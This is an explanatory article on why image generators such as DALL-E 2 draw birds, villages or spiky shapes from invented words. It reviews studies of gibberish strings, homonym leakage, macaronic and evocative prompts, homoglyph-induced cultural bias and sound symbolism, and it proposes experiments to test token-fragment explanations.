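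Research on Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows why the control matters. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) entered 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, corrupted words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, abbreviations, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They sorted the 520 resulting images by eye and found ten "default images", pictures that recurred for unrelated prompts. One, named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be. Birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common motifs.

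All 130 prompts used the same seed, which may have made the pictures more alike. But Simonen and colleagues also searched 757,728 images that Midjourney had made from 189,432 short prompts written by users. They grouped images that looked similar, kept only the groups whose prompts had little in common, and found default images there too.

The motifs in these pictures, much like the subjects of the gibberish strings, survive a change of style but tend to disappear in longer prompts with familiar words. Simonen and colleagues compare known concepts to magnets that overshadow unknown ones. For example, "trump" or even "donald" may bring a certain US president into many different contexts. So a string can keep its subject across styles and lose it in a longer sentence even when the subject has nothing to do with the string. If DALL-E 2 had a default picture of birds, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might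 be one of many strings that produce it.

The best evidence that DALL-E 2 didn't draw birds for everything it failed to recognize comes from Janelle Shane's informal trials, in which none of the nine strings gave birds consistently. Nine strings are a small sample, though. Even if 28% of all strings reliably gave birds, a random set of nine would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Her trials make it unlikely that birds are a very common default, but they don't show whether one string in ten or one in ten thousand behaves like "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

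### Real words with unintended meanings

Even real words don't always keep their meaning in DALL-E 2 when the prompt changes, although Hilton's tests rely on the assumption that meaningful words do. Rassin and colleagues wrote 17 prompts around homonyms, words with two unrelated senses, and generated 12 images from each. In 164 of the 204 images in their table, or 80%, DALL-E 2 drew both senses. (Their text gives almost the same percentage but a total of 216 images.) "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" gave both the animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 images. "A person with metal nails" had the lowest rate, 6 of 12.

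As with gibberish, the rest of the prompt helps determine what a real word adds to an image. Most of the 17 words produced only one sense when used alone, and only "bass" and "date" produced two. "Fan" alone produced the cooling device, but "A fan at a hot sports event" produced both the device and a sports fan in all 12 images. More specific wording could remove the extra sense. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

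Rassin and colleagues also found that a word could change something it had no grammatical connection with. For these tests they used controls, prompts with a small change that should prevent the leak:

| Prompt | What leaked | Images | Control prompt | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish and a gold ingot | A golden fish | 12 of 12 | A fish and an ingot | 0 of 12 |
| A zebra and a street | A pedestrian crossing | 10 of 12 | A zebra and a gravel street | 0 of 12 |
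| A seal is opening a letter | A seal on the letter | 10 of 12 | A large water mammal is opening a letter | 1 of 12 |
| A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site | A construction crane | 12 of 12 | A bird and a construction site | 0 of 12 |

In six pairs like the one with the gold ingot, where a modifier affected a second object, the leak appeared in 70 of 72 images, compared with 11 of 72 for the controls. In ten pairs like the one with the zebra, where one object changed another, it appeared in 111 of 120 images, compared with 8 of 120 for the controls. In the crane example, the prompt described the bird without using the word "crane", but the description still brought in the machine of the same name. An unexpected object in a picture can therefore come from an association several steps away from the letters the user typed.

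Rassin and colleagues chose prompts that would reveal the problem clearly, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger test with a far lower rate. It used 171 homonyms as one-word prompts, with 50 seeds each, on 11 openly available models. Human labellers judged that 95% of the images did not show two senses at once. The two results are compatible, because the larger test didn't include DALL-E 2 and its one-word prompts lacked the context that had brought out the second sense in most of the earlier examples.

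In a smaller test, Kaskov and colleagues found that context could also help a model draw the intended meaning. They translated short Russian prompts into English words with several senses and gave these to the image model Playground 2.5, which drew the wrong sense in 50% of images. When a language model first expanded the Russian prompts, the error rate fell to 22%.

So a change of subject in Hilton's style tests doesn't by itself prove that a string had no meaning before. But real words in these experiments mostly kept their original subject and picked up extra content. When DALL-E 2 drew two kinds of bat, one was still the animal, and when it added a gold ingot, the fish was still there. The weaker gibberish string, the one for bugs, lost its only content in the cartoon test, where grandmothers replaced the bugs. The bird string changed less, from birds to other things that fly.

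In newer models, the meaning of one part of a prompt can still affect another. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) found that the meaning of words requested only as lettering also changed the surrounding scene. On average, this leakage exceeded the study's threshold in four models, including GPT-Image-2 and FLUX-2-dev. It could happen even when the lettering was correct, so poor spelling wasn't the only cause.

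*Follow the Flow* (2025) traced some leaks between objects in Flux models to the text encoder, which had mixed information from one item into the tokens of another before the image network used them. The researchers encoded an affected item separately, with only its own modifiers, and put the resulting vectors back into the prompt. This reduced the share of prompts with leakage to 20% in Flux-Dev and 14% in Flux-Schnell. The same method could show where a gibberish string loses its meaning. If encoding the string alone and inserting its vectors into a prompt with "cartoon" brought back the bugs, the encoder would be responsible for the images showing grandmothers instead of bugs. Otherwise, the cause would more likely lie in the image network.

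## Fragments of real words inside gibberish strings

If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" really does produce birds more reliably than other nonsense, the leading explanation is that it contains pieces of real bird names. DALL-E 2 receives a prompt as tokens, and a word that nobody has written before can still consist of tokens that appear in thousands of captions. If many of those captions came with photographs of birds, the tokens could be enough to produce birds.

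### "Apoploe" and two families of birds

The Conversation pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family. Millière compares it with both Apodidae and Ploceidae, the weaver family, and finds that it shares tokens with each. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a possible split of the invented word, which makes the overlap easy to see (the dot marks the end of a word):

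- apoploe → apo + plo + e·
- Apodidae → apo + …
- Ploceidae → plo + …

CLIP's token list marks the ends of words but not their beginnings. The "plo" in the middle of "apoploe" is therefore the same token as the "plo" at the start of "Ploceidae".

The text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token, and that vector is trained only on captions that contain the token. Common words with the same letters may not affect it. "Apollo", for example, is probably frequent enough to be a single token, in which case captions about Apollo don't contain the token "apo". If many of the rarer words that do contain the token are names of birds, its vector may become associated with birds. The search terms that Radford and colleagues used to collect CLIP's captions included titles of Wikipedia articles, so the data could well contain such names. But OpenAI has not released the captions, so outsiders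 can't count how often "apo" and "plo" appear next to pictures of birds.

Daras and Dimakis had considered whether their strings were misspellings of words in other languages, but they found no examples. Such a search could easily miss this overlap, because "Apoploe" joins the beginnings of two family names rather than misspelling either one.

People made this comparison after they had seen the birds, which weakens it. "Apo" also begins Apocynaceae, the plant family that includes oleander, and "plo" begins Plotosidae, a family of catfish. If DALL-E 2 had drawn flowers or fish, someone could have found a suitable Latin name just as easily.

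### What Daras's counts support

Daras responded to the suggestion by typing the real names into DALL-E 2 and counting birds:

| Prompt | Images with birds |
|---|---|
| Apodidae | about 1 in 10 |
| Apodidae Ploceidae | 10 in 10 |
| Apoploe | 10 in 10 |

The last row shows that the second word, "vesrreaitais", isn't needed to produce birds. This may also explain why the version ending in "-tars" on Daras and Dimakis's project page produced birds, since the changed letter is in that word. An explanation therefore has to cover only three tokens instead of the whole phrase.

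The first row does not fit the simplest version of the fragment explanation well. If "Apoploe" gave birds because it resembled "Apodidae", then "Apodidae" should work at least as well, but it gave birds in only one image out of ten, compared with ten out of ten for "Apoploe". CLIP's encoder passes information only forwards, so when each word is the whole prompt, the first token, "apo", has the same vector in both. The difference must therefore come from the later tokens.

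The obvious candidate is "plo", which fits the second row, where adding "Ploceidae" produced birds again. But Daras's counts don't include "Ploceidae" alone. If that name, which refers to the weaver family, also gives ten birds out of ten, it may account for the whole result and "apo" may contribute nothing. If it gives only one or two, the combination matters. Two Latin family names in a row may also have helped by making the prompt look like a field guide label.

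The counts are compatible with the fragment explanation, but they are a weak test of it. Each row is ten images from one prompt. "Apodidae" is the only prompt with "apo" but not "plo", and none has "plo" without "apo".

*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* describes how the same idea might apply to the bug string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Its pieces might occur with bugs in half of the training examples and with assorted animals in the rest. This mixture could leave the string with an embedding between several subjects, which would make the pictures vary without the model looking up a different training example for each one.

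The Conversation doubted that tokens fully explained the effect, partly because removing single characters from the gibberish words seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways. That observation may support the token explanation. Removing the "l" from "apoploe" leaves "apopoe", which can't contain the token "plo", while removing the final "e" might leave both "apo" and "plo" intact. If the fragment explanation is right, the first deletion should reduce the number of birds in the images more than the second. The article doesn't report which letters people removed or what the resulting images showed.

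### Building a string from four languages

A stronger test is to start with the fragments and see whether the picture follows. This is what Millière did with macaronic prompting, a method named after verse that mixes languages. He took words for one thing in several languages, cut pieces out of them and joined the pieces into a new word. His best-known example starts with four words for "birds":

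- uccelli (Italian) → ucc
- oiseaux (French) → oise
- Vögel (German) → gel
- pájaros (Spanish) → jaros

Together the fragments make "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds from it. Millière chose the subject before he built the string, so the result avoids the main problem with "Apoploe", where people looked for a matching name afterwards. He reports similar results for other subjects. In the table, parentheses mark the letters he left out.

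| String | Subject | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| farpapmaripterling | Butterfly | far(falla), pap(illon), marip(osa), (Schmet)terling |
| coniglapkaninc | Rabbit | conig(lio), lap(in), Kaninc(hen) |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | Cliff | falai(se), scoglie(ra), Klipp(e), (ac)antilado |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizard | Eide(chse), lucert(ola), lagar(to), (li)zard |

The method depends on the model linking the source words to their meanings, which DALL-E 2 doesn't do equally well in every language. Saxon and Wang's (2023) benchmark, CoCo-CroLa, measures whether an image generator draws the same concept when the prompt names it in different languages. They compared DALL-E 2 with three other models in seven languages, including German and Spanish but not French or Italian. Even for "dog", "airplane" and "face", the consistency and correctness of the pictures varied considerably with the model and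 the language. Crediting all four pieces of "uccoisegeljaros" therefore requires checking that DALL-E 2 draws birds when prompted with each source word separately. If it does so only for "pájaros", the other pieces are probably padding.

If the model does know the words, several weak fragments could work better together than one alone. Suppose, as a simplification, that the encoder adds up a vector for each fragment. Each vector has a component of 0.3 in the direction of "bird" and an unrelated component of length 1, and the unrelated components are all at right angles to one another. With n fragments, the bird component grows n times but the unrelated part only √n times, so the cosine similarity to "bird" is

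cos = 0.3n / √(0.09n² + n)

This gives 0.29 for one fragment, 0.39 for two and 0.51 for four. The unrelated meanings partly cancel each other out, while the shared one adds up. This could also explain why "Apodidae" was weak alone but strong next to a second bird family's name.

The real encoder does much more than add, but some evidence suggests that image generators can handle sums of this kind. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes a property called token additivity. When the researchers added the output vectors of several tokens and gave the image network the sum, it produced an image with the attributes of all of them. This support is indirect because they added vectors that the encoder had already produced, whereas with a macaronic string the encoder itself has to derive meaning from word fragments.

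### Macaronic strings in sentences

Millière used the lizard string, with some success, in his prompt about an "eidelucertlagarzard" eating a "maripofarterling". The second string is another word for a butterfly, made from "maripo", "far" and "terling". In Hilton's trials, by contrast, the bug string no longer produced bugs after he added a style. This suggests that strings made from chosen fragments keep their meaning better than strings copied out of a picture.

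The sentence helps the model a good deal, though. The words "eating a" suggest that the first string is a creature and the second its food, and lizards eat insects. The string for the lizard also ends in "zard", and if DALL-E 2 treats the whole word as a misspelled "lizard", foreign fragments explain little. A better test would put the strings in an unlikely scene, such as a cliff on a dinner plate, and then replace one of them with a nonsense word of the same length. If the butterfly still appeared after its string was replaced, it would have come from the rest of the sentence.

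### Strings that ignore the token boundaries

Millière also tried strings that cut across token boundaries, and "voiscellpajaraux" still produced images of birds. It can be read as V(ögel), ois(eaux), (uc)cell(i), pajar(os) and (oise)aux, which are pieces of the same four words but don't match the tokens into which CLIP divides them. This suggests that shared tokens alone don't explain the images.

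Even "uccoisegeljaros" doesn't preserve every token of the words it combines. "Gel" comes from the end of the German "Vögel", where CLIP's tokenizer would attach an end-of-word mark to it. In the hybrid, "jaros" follows, so the mark is gone and any token there must be a different entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, with its own vector.

Joining pieces of words can also create unintended tokens. In the software library Towhee's copy of CLIP's tokenizer code, the program merges whichever neighbouring pair ranks highest in its list, with no information about where one borrowed piece ends and the next begins. A small merge list from Sennrich and colleagues, for example, contains "l + o → lo" and "lo + w → low". If "el" and "ow" are joined to make "elow", a tokenizer using this list splits the result into "e" and "low". The original pieces are gone, and "low", which was in neither of them, is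 now a token with its own meaning.

"Voiscellpajaraux" could still produce birds for several reasons. The simplest is that DALL-E 2 responds almost entirely to one fragment, "pajar", which contains five of the seven letters in "pájaros", apart from the accent. People who write Spanish online often omit accents, so the model may treat the string as a badly misspelled Spanish word surrounded by extra letters. The same explanation could apply to "coniglapkaninc", because "kaninc" is most of "Kaninchen". Such strings would confirm that fragments matter, but not that mixing languages does.

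The encoder may also have learned to associate many token sequences with the same subject. CLIP's training captions presumably include misspellings, plurals and compounds of an animal's name, which the tokenizer splits in different places even though the pictures show the same animal. If so, a string wouldn't need the exact tokens of "pájaros" to produce birds, only a sequence close enough to some variant.

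In *51 Ways to Spell the Image Giraffe*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker congress, Liu and Kühr tested how image models respond to the word "giraffe" when it is split into unusual tokens. CLIP-style token lists usually have a single token for "giraffe", but the word can also be built from smaller tokens, as in "gi|ra|ffe" or "g|i|r|af|fe". The vocabulary they examined allows 51 such combinations. An ordinary prompt can't produce most of them, because the tokenizer always chooses the same split, so Liu and Kühr fed the tokens directly to the models. Splits such as "g|iraffe" and "gir|affe" still gave recognizable results. The beginning and end of the word seemed to matter most.

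This is good evidence that different tokens with the same spelling can lead to the same picture. It's weaker evidence for macaronic strings, because all the letters of "giraffe" stayed in order, whereas "voiscellpajaraux" combines parts of four words and splits "oiseaux" around pieces of two others. The summary of the talk also gives no success rate for the 51 splits.

DALL-E 2 may also be responding to the overall look of the string, much as "two Latin names in a row" might have helped with the swifts and weavers. Millière's examples can't show which explanation is right, because the samples were small and he judged the pictures by eye. Someone who knows that a string contains four words for butterfly may count a moth or a flower with wing-shaped petals as a butterfly.

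### Tracing a word's picture to its tokens

Researchers have since developed ways to see which token carries a word's meaning, although they have mostly applied them to ordinary words. *Follow the Flow* did this by letting the encoder process a whole prompt, keeping the output vectors of a chosen set of tokens S, and replacing all the others with vectors from empty padding:

t̃ᵢ = hᵢ if token i is in S, otherwise pᵢ

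Here hᵢ is the token's output vector and pᵢ is the padding vector for the same position. An image generated from the result shows what the chosen tokens contribute on their own. The image generator FLUX, for example, splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". Only "lic" produced a pelican by itself.

The researchers ran this test on 3,891 words and phrases. In 89% of cases, at least one token could produce the subject by itself, and usually only one or two could. In words and phrases with several tokens, 52% of the tokens couldn't do this. When the researchers removed those tokens, about 98% of the images that had matched their prompt still matched it.

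The study shows where the meaning of a known word ends up after the encoder has processed it. By the time the researchers isolated the vector for "lic", the encoder had already combined it with "pe" and "an", so the result doesn't directly confirm that a fragment can produce an image by itself. "Lic" also occurs in "garlic" and "lick", where it doesn't mean "pelican". "Apoploe" isn't a known word, and the study excluded rare words and misspellings.

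The study also found little evidence that frequent association decides which fragment matters. The correlation between a token's ability to represent a word and how often the two occurred together in training text was only about 0.15. The correlation with the number of letter changes needed to turn the token into the whole word was somewhat stronger, at about −0.4, so tokens that resembled the word more closely did better. Even so, the "T" in "T-shirt" could be enough to represent the whole word. These figures come from a preliminary analysis of FLUX's main text encoder, T5, in which information flows in both directions.

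CLIP, which is more relevant to DALL-E 2, behaves differently. *Follow the Flow* found that in an image generator with CLIP, a word's last token was most likely to represent it, but most of the meaning had moved to a single summary token for the whole text. The other tokens were weak when used alone. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) tested this by replacing either the word vectors or the end-of-text vectors with zeros or random noise. The images matched the prompt much better when the end-of-text vectors were left intact. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* found that the end-of-text vectors alone produced images very similar to those from the full prompt.

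DALL-E 2's text embedding comes from the same end-of-text position, so "apo" is unlikely to draw one part of a bird and "plo" another. If fragments explain the bird string, they do so by changing the encoder's summary of the whole sequence. A token's effect could then depend heavily on its neighbours, so "apo" might produce birds when followed by "plo" and something else when followed by the rest of "Apodidae". Finding a shared token would therefore not be enough to predict the picture.

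### An experiment that could decide

To find out what each fragment contributes, an experimenter would have to swap them one at a time. For example, replacing "jaros" in "uccoisegeljaros" with "tanas", from the Spanish "ventanas" (windows), gives "uccoisegeltanas", which has the same number of letters and still looks like a mixture of Romance and German words. The experimenter would run both strings through CLIP's tokenizer and keep the pair only if they had the same number of tokens and the swap didn't change the tokens of the other fragments.

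With four slots, each holding either a bird fragment or an unrelated one, there are 16 versions of the string. If p is the probability that a version produces a bird, a simple model for the results is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

where xᵢ is 1 if slot i holds a bird fragment and 0 if it doesn't. Each b measures how much that fragment adds. If the meaning accumulates from all four languages, all the b's should be clearly positive. If DALL-E 2 mainly recognizes a mangled "pájaros", only b₄ should be large. If the string works because of its general look, replacing fragments with similar-looking ones should make little difference and all the b's should be close to zero.

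One set of 16 strings isn't enough, since the pictures from each string share an embedding. The experiment would need many sets, with different fragments and subjects, and relatively few pictures per string. Software could count the pictures that contain the subject. *Follow the Flow* used a model that answers questions about images for this, and in the test of single words and phrases the model agreed with human judgments about 93% of the time. The software shouldn't receive the prompt, and preferably shouldn't be CLIP, which might make the same mistakes about the picture as it made about the string.

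The same design would settle the question about "Apoploe". A first test could use four strings: the original, one with "apo" replaced by a different token, one with "plo" replaced, and one with both replaced. Prompting with "Ploceidae" alone would supply the count missing from Daras's results.

Separating the effect of tokens from that of spelling requires a second experiment that keeps the letters the same and changes only how they are split into tokens, as Liu and Kühr did with "giraffe". If "uccoisegeljaros" produced birds only with its normal tokens, the particular tokens would matter. If it produced birds with nearly every split, the encoder would have learned something closer to the spelling. DALL-E 2's users could not run this test because they could submit only text, but an open model with CLIP's encoder accepts token numbers directly.

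## The look and sound of an invented word

DALL-E 2 draws a recognizable kind of picture for some invented words that contain no part of any name for what it draws. Millière calls the deliberate use of such words evocative prompting. It imitates the general form of a class of words, such as their usual endings and letter combinations, whereas macaronic prompting joins pieces of real words for one chosen subject.

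### Invented species, medicines and villages

The scientific name of a species has two parts and usually looks like Latin. When Millière typed made-up names in this style, DALL-E 2 drew organisms. He also imitated the names of medicines and places, and in some strings he attached Latin-looking endings to pieces of English words.

| String | What it imitates | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|---|
| vacyloraxin | A medicine | Medicines |
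| Woldenbüchel | A German place name | A German or Austrian village |
| Valtorigiano | An Italian place name | An old Italian town |
| Beaussoncour | A French place name | A historic French town |
| flyosus wingensis | A species, with "flying" and "winged" | Flying insects |
| watosus swimensis | A species, with "water" and "swimming" | Aquatic animals |
| scariosus ferocianensis | A species, with "scary" and "ferocious" | Scorpions and similar creatures |
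| cutiosus adorablensis | A species, with "cute" and "adorable" | Cute mammals |

In the last four strings, the endings seem to suggest an organism, and the English pieces loosely narrow down which one. "Fly" and "wing" suit birds as well as insects, but "fly" is also the name of an insect, which may have favored insects.

"Apoploe vesrreaitais" could work in a similar way. It could pass for a two-part species name, which might lead DALL-E 2 to draw an animal or plant, and "apo" and "plo" might then narrow this to birds. The two-part form can't be essential, though, because "Apoploe" alone was enough to produce birds.

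The effect of a word's form is hard to separate completely from the effect of its fragments. The ending "-ensis" means "from" a certain place and appears in many species names, so its tokens have probably occurred in many captions of plants and animals. Büchel is a real village in western Germany. These fragments don't name the thing in the picture, but they still occur in the training data. The main difference between "-ensis" and "pajar" in a macaronic string is that "-ensis" fits thousands of subjects instead of one.

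Millière shows sample pictures for each string but gives no success rates. He says that evocative prompting mostly produces vague associations and that there is no principled way to build a string for a particular subject. The organisms are the least surprising result, since birds, trees and flowers also appeared when Simonen and colleagues gave Midjourney prompts it was unlikely to recognize. The medicines are more informative, since none of Janelle Shane's nine strings produced them.

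Different models can draw different subjects for the same invented word. For "Beaussoncour", DALL-E mini, a smaller model from other developers, drew something like 17th-century French portraits instead of a town. For "voiscellpajaraux", which DALL-E 2 drew as birds, it drew houses. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini responded to the French look of the whole word rather than the pieces meaning "bird". But it also drew houses for his lizard string, which looks much less French, so it may draw houses for many unfamiliar words.

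### Look-alike letters from other scripts

Changing a single character in a prompt can be enough to steer the picture towards a particular country's imagery. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A are homoglyphs, which means they look the same but computers store them under different numbers. If someone replaces a Latin letter with a homoglyph, a reader still sees an ordinary English prompt, but the text encoder receives different tokens.

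Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced letters in prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with similar-looking characters from other scripts, in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*. For "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 drew women from different cultural backgrounds. When they replaced the "o" in "of" with a lookalike from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script, the faces, clothing and jewellery matched stereotypes of the corresponding culture. A Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. The Scandinavian "Å", which is easier to spot, produced cities by the water.

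They then measured the effect in Stable Diffusion v1.5. They wrote 30 prompts with a gap, such as "A small # town", and generated pictures with the gap left out and with a foreign character in it, using the same seeds. A separate CLIP model compared each picture with a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town":

Relative Bias = average of [S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z)

Here z is the prompt that names the culture, x is a picture made without the character, x̃ is the matching picture made with the character, and S is the cosine similarity. If the character raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.25, the bias is 25%. The Greek character mainly affected pictures of buildings. The Korean one strongly affected pictures of people, and the Cyrillic one had a weaker effect overall.

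Two further experiments point to the text encoder as the cause. In one, Struppek and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of non-Latin and Latin characters and added it to the embedding of a plain English prompt. The pictures shifted towards the culture associated with the non-Latin characters, though the prompt contained no foreign characters. In the other, they retrained only the text encoder, for 500 steps, so that a prompt with a foreign "o" got almost the same embedding as one with a Latin "o". This removed nearly all of the bias.

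A Greek letter inside "of" doesn't name anything, so its effect probably comes from captions that contain Greek text, which tend to accompany pictures from Greece. This would also explain why Struppek and colleagues found a significant association between script and culture for all five scripts they tested in the ordinary CLIP encoder, but none in a version trained on about a hundred languages. If a model learns from many Greek captions about cars, food and football, Greek letters no longer indicate Greece in particular.

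Some of the effect of "Woldenbüchel" may come from the "ü", which could easily be tested by typing "Woldenbuchel" instead. The "look" of a word is also an imprecise term, since the experiments show that the Latin and Greek "A" affect the picture differently even though they look identical to a reader.

### Kiki, bouba and 648 pseudowords

The sounds that letters stand for may also affect the pictures a model generates. In one psychology experiment, people see a rounded shape and a spiky one and decide which is "bouba" and which is "kiki". About 95% choose "bouba" for the rounded shape, according to *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026). Psychologists call this kind of link between sound and meaning "sound symbolism".

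Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, looked for the same pattern in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They sorted letters by the sounds they usually represent in English:

- **Sharp:** p, t, k, s, h and x, with the vowels e and i
- **Round:** b, d, g, m, n and l, with the vowels o and u
- **Either:** a

Each pseudoword has three syllables, and the last repeats the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Six consonants and three vowels make 18 syllables per group, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 sharp pseudowords and 324 round ones. All of them follow the same pattern, so length and structure can't explain a difference between the groups.

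Alper and Averbuch-Elor put each pseudoword into the prompt "a 3D rendering of a ⟨w⟩ shaped object". For CLIP, they used the text embedding of this prompt. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 50 pictures per pseudoword and averaged the pictures' CLIP embeddings. They then needed a way to measure sharpness, and built it from 20 adjectives:

- **Sharp:** sharp, spiky, angular, jagged, hard, edgy, pointed, prickly, rugged, uneven
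- **Round:** round, circular, soft, fat, chubby, curved, smooth, plush, plump, rotund

They embedded a similar prompt for each adjective, scaled every vector to length 1, and subtracted the sum of the round vectors from the sum of the sharp ones. The result, w, points from "round" towards "sharp". A pseudoword's score γ is its projection onto that direction:

w = Σ(sharp adjectives) − Σ(round adjectives)

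γ = (v / ‖v‖) · (w / ‖w‖)

where v is the pseudoword's embedding. For a small example, take one sharp adjective at (0.8, 0.6) and one round adjective at (0.6, 0.8). Their difference is (0.2, −0.2), or about (0.71, −0.71) after scaling. The sharp adjective itself scores 0.14 and the round one −0.14, while a pseudoword halfway between them scores 0. Anything that the two kinds of adjective have in common, such as occurring in prompts about 3D objects, largely cancels out.

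Alper and Averbuch-Elor used ROC-AUC to test whether the scores separated the two groups. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sharp pseudoword scores higher than a randomly chosen round one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship. If the two groups are the same size, τ is about 0.71 × (2 × AUC − 1), so perfect separation would give a τ of about 0.71. The last column shows how far "kiki" ranks above "bouba" when all the pseudowords are ordered by sharpness.

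| Model | AUC | τ | Kiki–bouba gap (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.77 | 0.39 | 52 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.34 | 80 |
| DeepFloyd-IF, an image generator | 0.63 | 0.18 | 27 |
| GALIP, an image generator | 0.62 | 0.17 | 41 |
| Kandinsky, an image generator | 0.59 | 0.12 | 36 |
| SMPNet, a text-only encoder | 0.76 | 0.37 | 42 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |

The other three image generators did worse than Stable Diffusion, but Alper and Averbuch-Elor made only one picture per pseudoword with them, so those scores are noisier.

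They also ran the test in reverse, using the pseudowords to define a direction and scoring the adjectives along it. The scores separated the 20 adjectives almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 for CLIP and 0.97 for Stable Diffusion. Among thousands of ordinary nouns, those at the round end for Stable Diffusion included "butterball" and "yolk", and those at the sharp end included "shard" and "origami".

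The models probably didn't learn this from descriptions of the psychology experiment. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion captions used to train such models and found only 12 that mentioned both "kiki" and "bouba" (after excluding a West African name). Stable Diffusion also didn't produce anything resembling the experiment when prompted for it directly.

### A tendency towards a shape

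In the Stable Diffusion test, CLIP models from the same family helped generate the pictures and judge them. Two of the paper's checks avoid this overlap. In one, software counted corners in the pictures and found an average of 12.75 for sharp pseudowords and 11.47 for round ones. This difference of about 11% is small but may well be real. Alper and Averbuch-Elor put the probability that it is due to chance below 10⁻³², but their calculation treats the 32,400 pictures as independent, even though each pseudoword was used to generate 50 of them.

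For the other check, Alper and Averbuch-Elor showed people pairs of pictures and asked which pseudoword went with which picture. One hundred people saw pictures made from "kiki" and "bouba" and matched 73% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Another 75 people saw pictures made from randomly chosen pseudowords, excluding those that resembled English words, and matched 55% correctly. A regression that adjusts for differences between people and between questions raises these rates to 89% and 78%. The unadjusted 55% better indicates how visible the effect is to someone looking at the pictures.

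The experiment therefore shows a graded tendency towards sharp or round shapes, not that "kitaki" names any particular thing. The prompt already called for a "shaped object", so the pseudoword only had to influence its shape. The tendency also holds more consistently for groups of pseudowords than for individual ones. Across nine versions of the prompt, CLIP's AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.84, but the gap between "kiki" and "bouba" ranged from 67 points in the expected direction to 35 points in the opposite direction.

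Word fragments may also have contributed. Alper and Averbuch-Elor found that pseudowords resembling real words, such as "donudo" for "doughnut", could produce pictures that resembled the real object. They removed these strings from the survey but not from the main set of 648. They say their method can't show how much of the effect comes from how the tokenizer divides the words.

### Whether the models link sounds with shapes

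CLIP's score of 0.77 compares text with text, because both the pseudowords and the adjectives went through the text encoder. It doesn't show that CLIP connects "kitaki" with a picture of a spiky shape. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) tested that link directly in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*. They showed pairs of simple drawings to two versions of CLIP. In each pair, one drawing was curved and the other jagged, but they were otherwise identical. For each drawing, the researchers took the label that CLIP rated most likely, and they counted a pair as correct only if both labels fit.

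With real adjectives such as "sharp" and "curved", CLIP succeeded in roughly 80% of cases. With pseudowords, including those from Alper and Averbuch-Elor, it mostly performed at chance and tended to choose the same few labels regardless of the drawing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also placed a curved and a jagged shape side by side and measured which one contributed more to CLIP's match with "bouba", "kiki" and two similar words. CLIP didn't reliably beat chance on this test either.

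The two studies can both be right. Suppose "kitaki" matches jagged drawings slightly better than curved ones, but another pseudoword matches every drawing better than "kitaki" does. The projection score can still detect the slight difference because it subtracts the round adjectives from the sharp ones, which removes most of a word's general similarity to everything. When all the labels are compared for a single drawing, the other pseudoword always scores higher than "kitaki" because the difference is too small to change the ranking.

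Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the projection score measures regularities in a language's vocabulary more than a link between sound and vision. They cite a replication by Iida and Funakura in which Japanese models didn't show the expected effect, even though Japanese speakers show it very strongly. Several Japanese words for plump or puffy things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby), begin with "p", although "p" is supposed to be a sharp sound. "Chubby" and "plump" are also among the adjectives that define roundness in the English test.

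The result for SMPNet supports this explanation, because it is a text-only encoder and did about as well as CLIP. Two smaller text-only encoders performed close to chance, so the evidence is mixed, but a model evidently doesn't need pictures to learn that certain letters often occur in words for round things. The source of this association may not matter much for an image generator. If the encoder puts "bodubo" a little closer to "plump" than to "jagged", guidance can carry that difference into the picture.

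Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, explain how written text could contain such patterns. English spelling follows sound fairly regularly, and some sounds are more common in words with certain meanings. The vowel in "mini", for instance, suits small things, although "small" is an exception. They showed pictures from DALL-E 3 to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three sizes of LLaVA, an open model, and asked which of two invented names fitted better. For spiky and rounded objects, the models mostly agreed with people no more often than chance. They did better with size, and GPT-4 agreed with people more than 90% of the time on some pairs, such as "Zil" and "Zal". These tests go from a picture to a name, so they don't show what a generator would draw from the names.

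Tests of newer models haven't produced clearer support. *Hearing Like Humans?* gave recorded speech to eight speech language models, which take in sound directly, and found that the open-weight ones failed to connect it with shapes. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is more relevant because it tested an image generator, using 200 nonsense words built from English sound clusters such as "cr-", "sn-" and "-oid". Linguists have long noticed that some clusters recur in words with related meanings, like the "gl-" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter".

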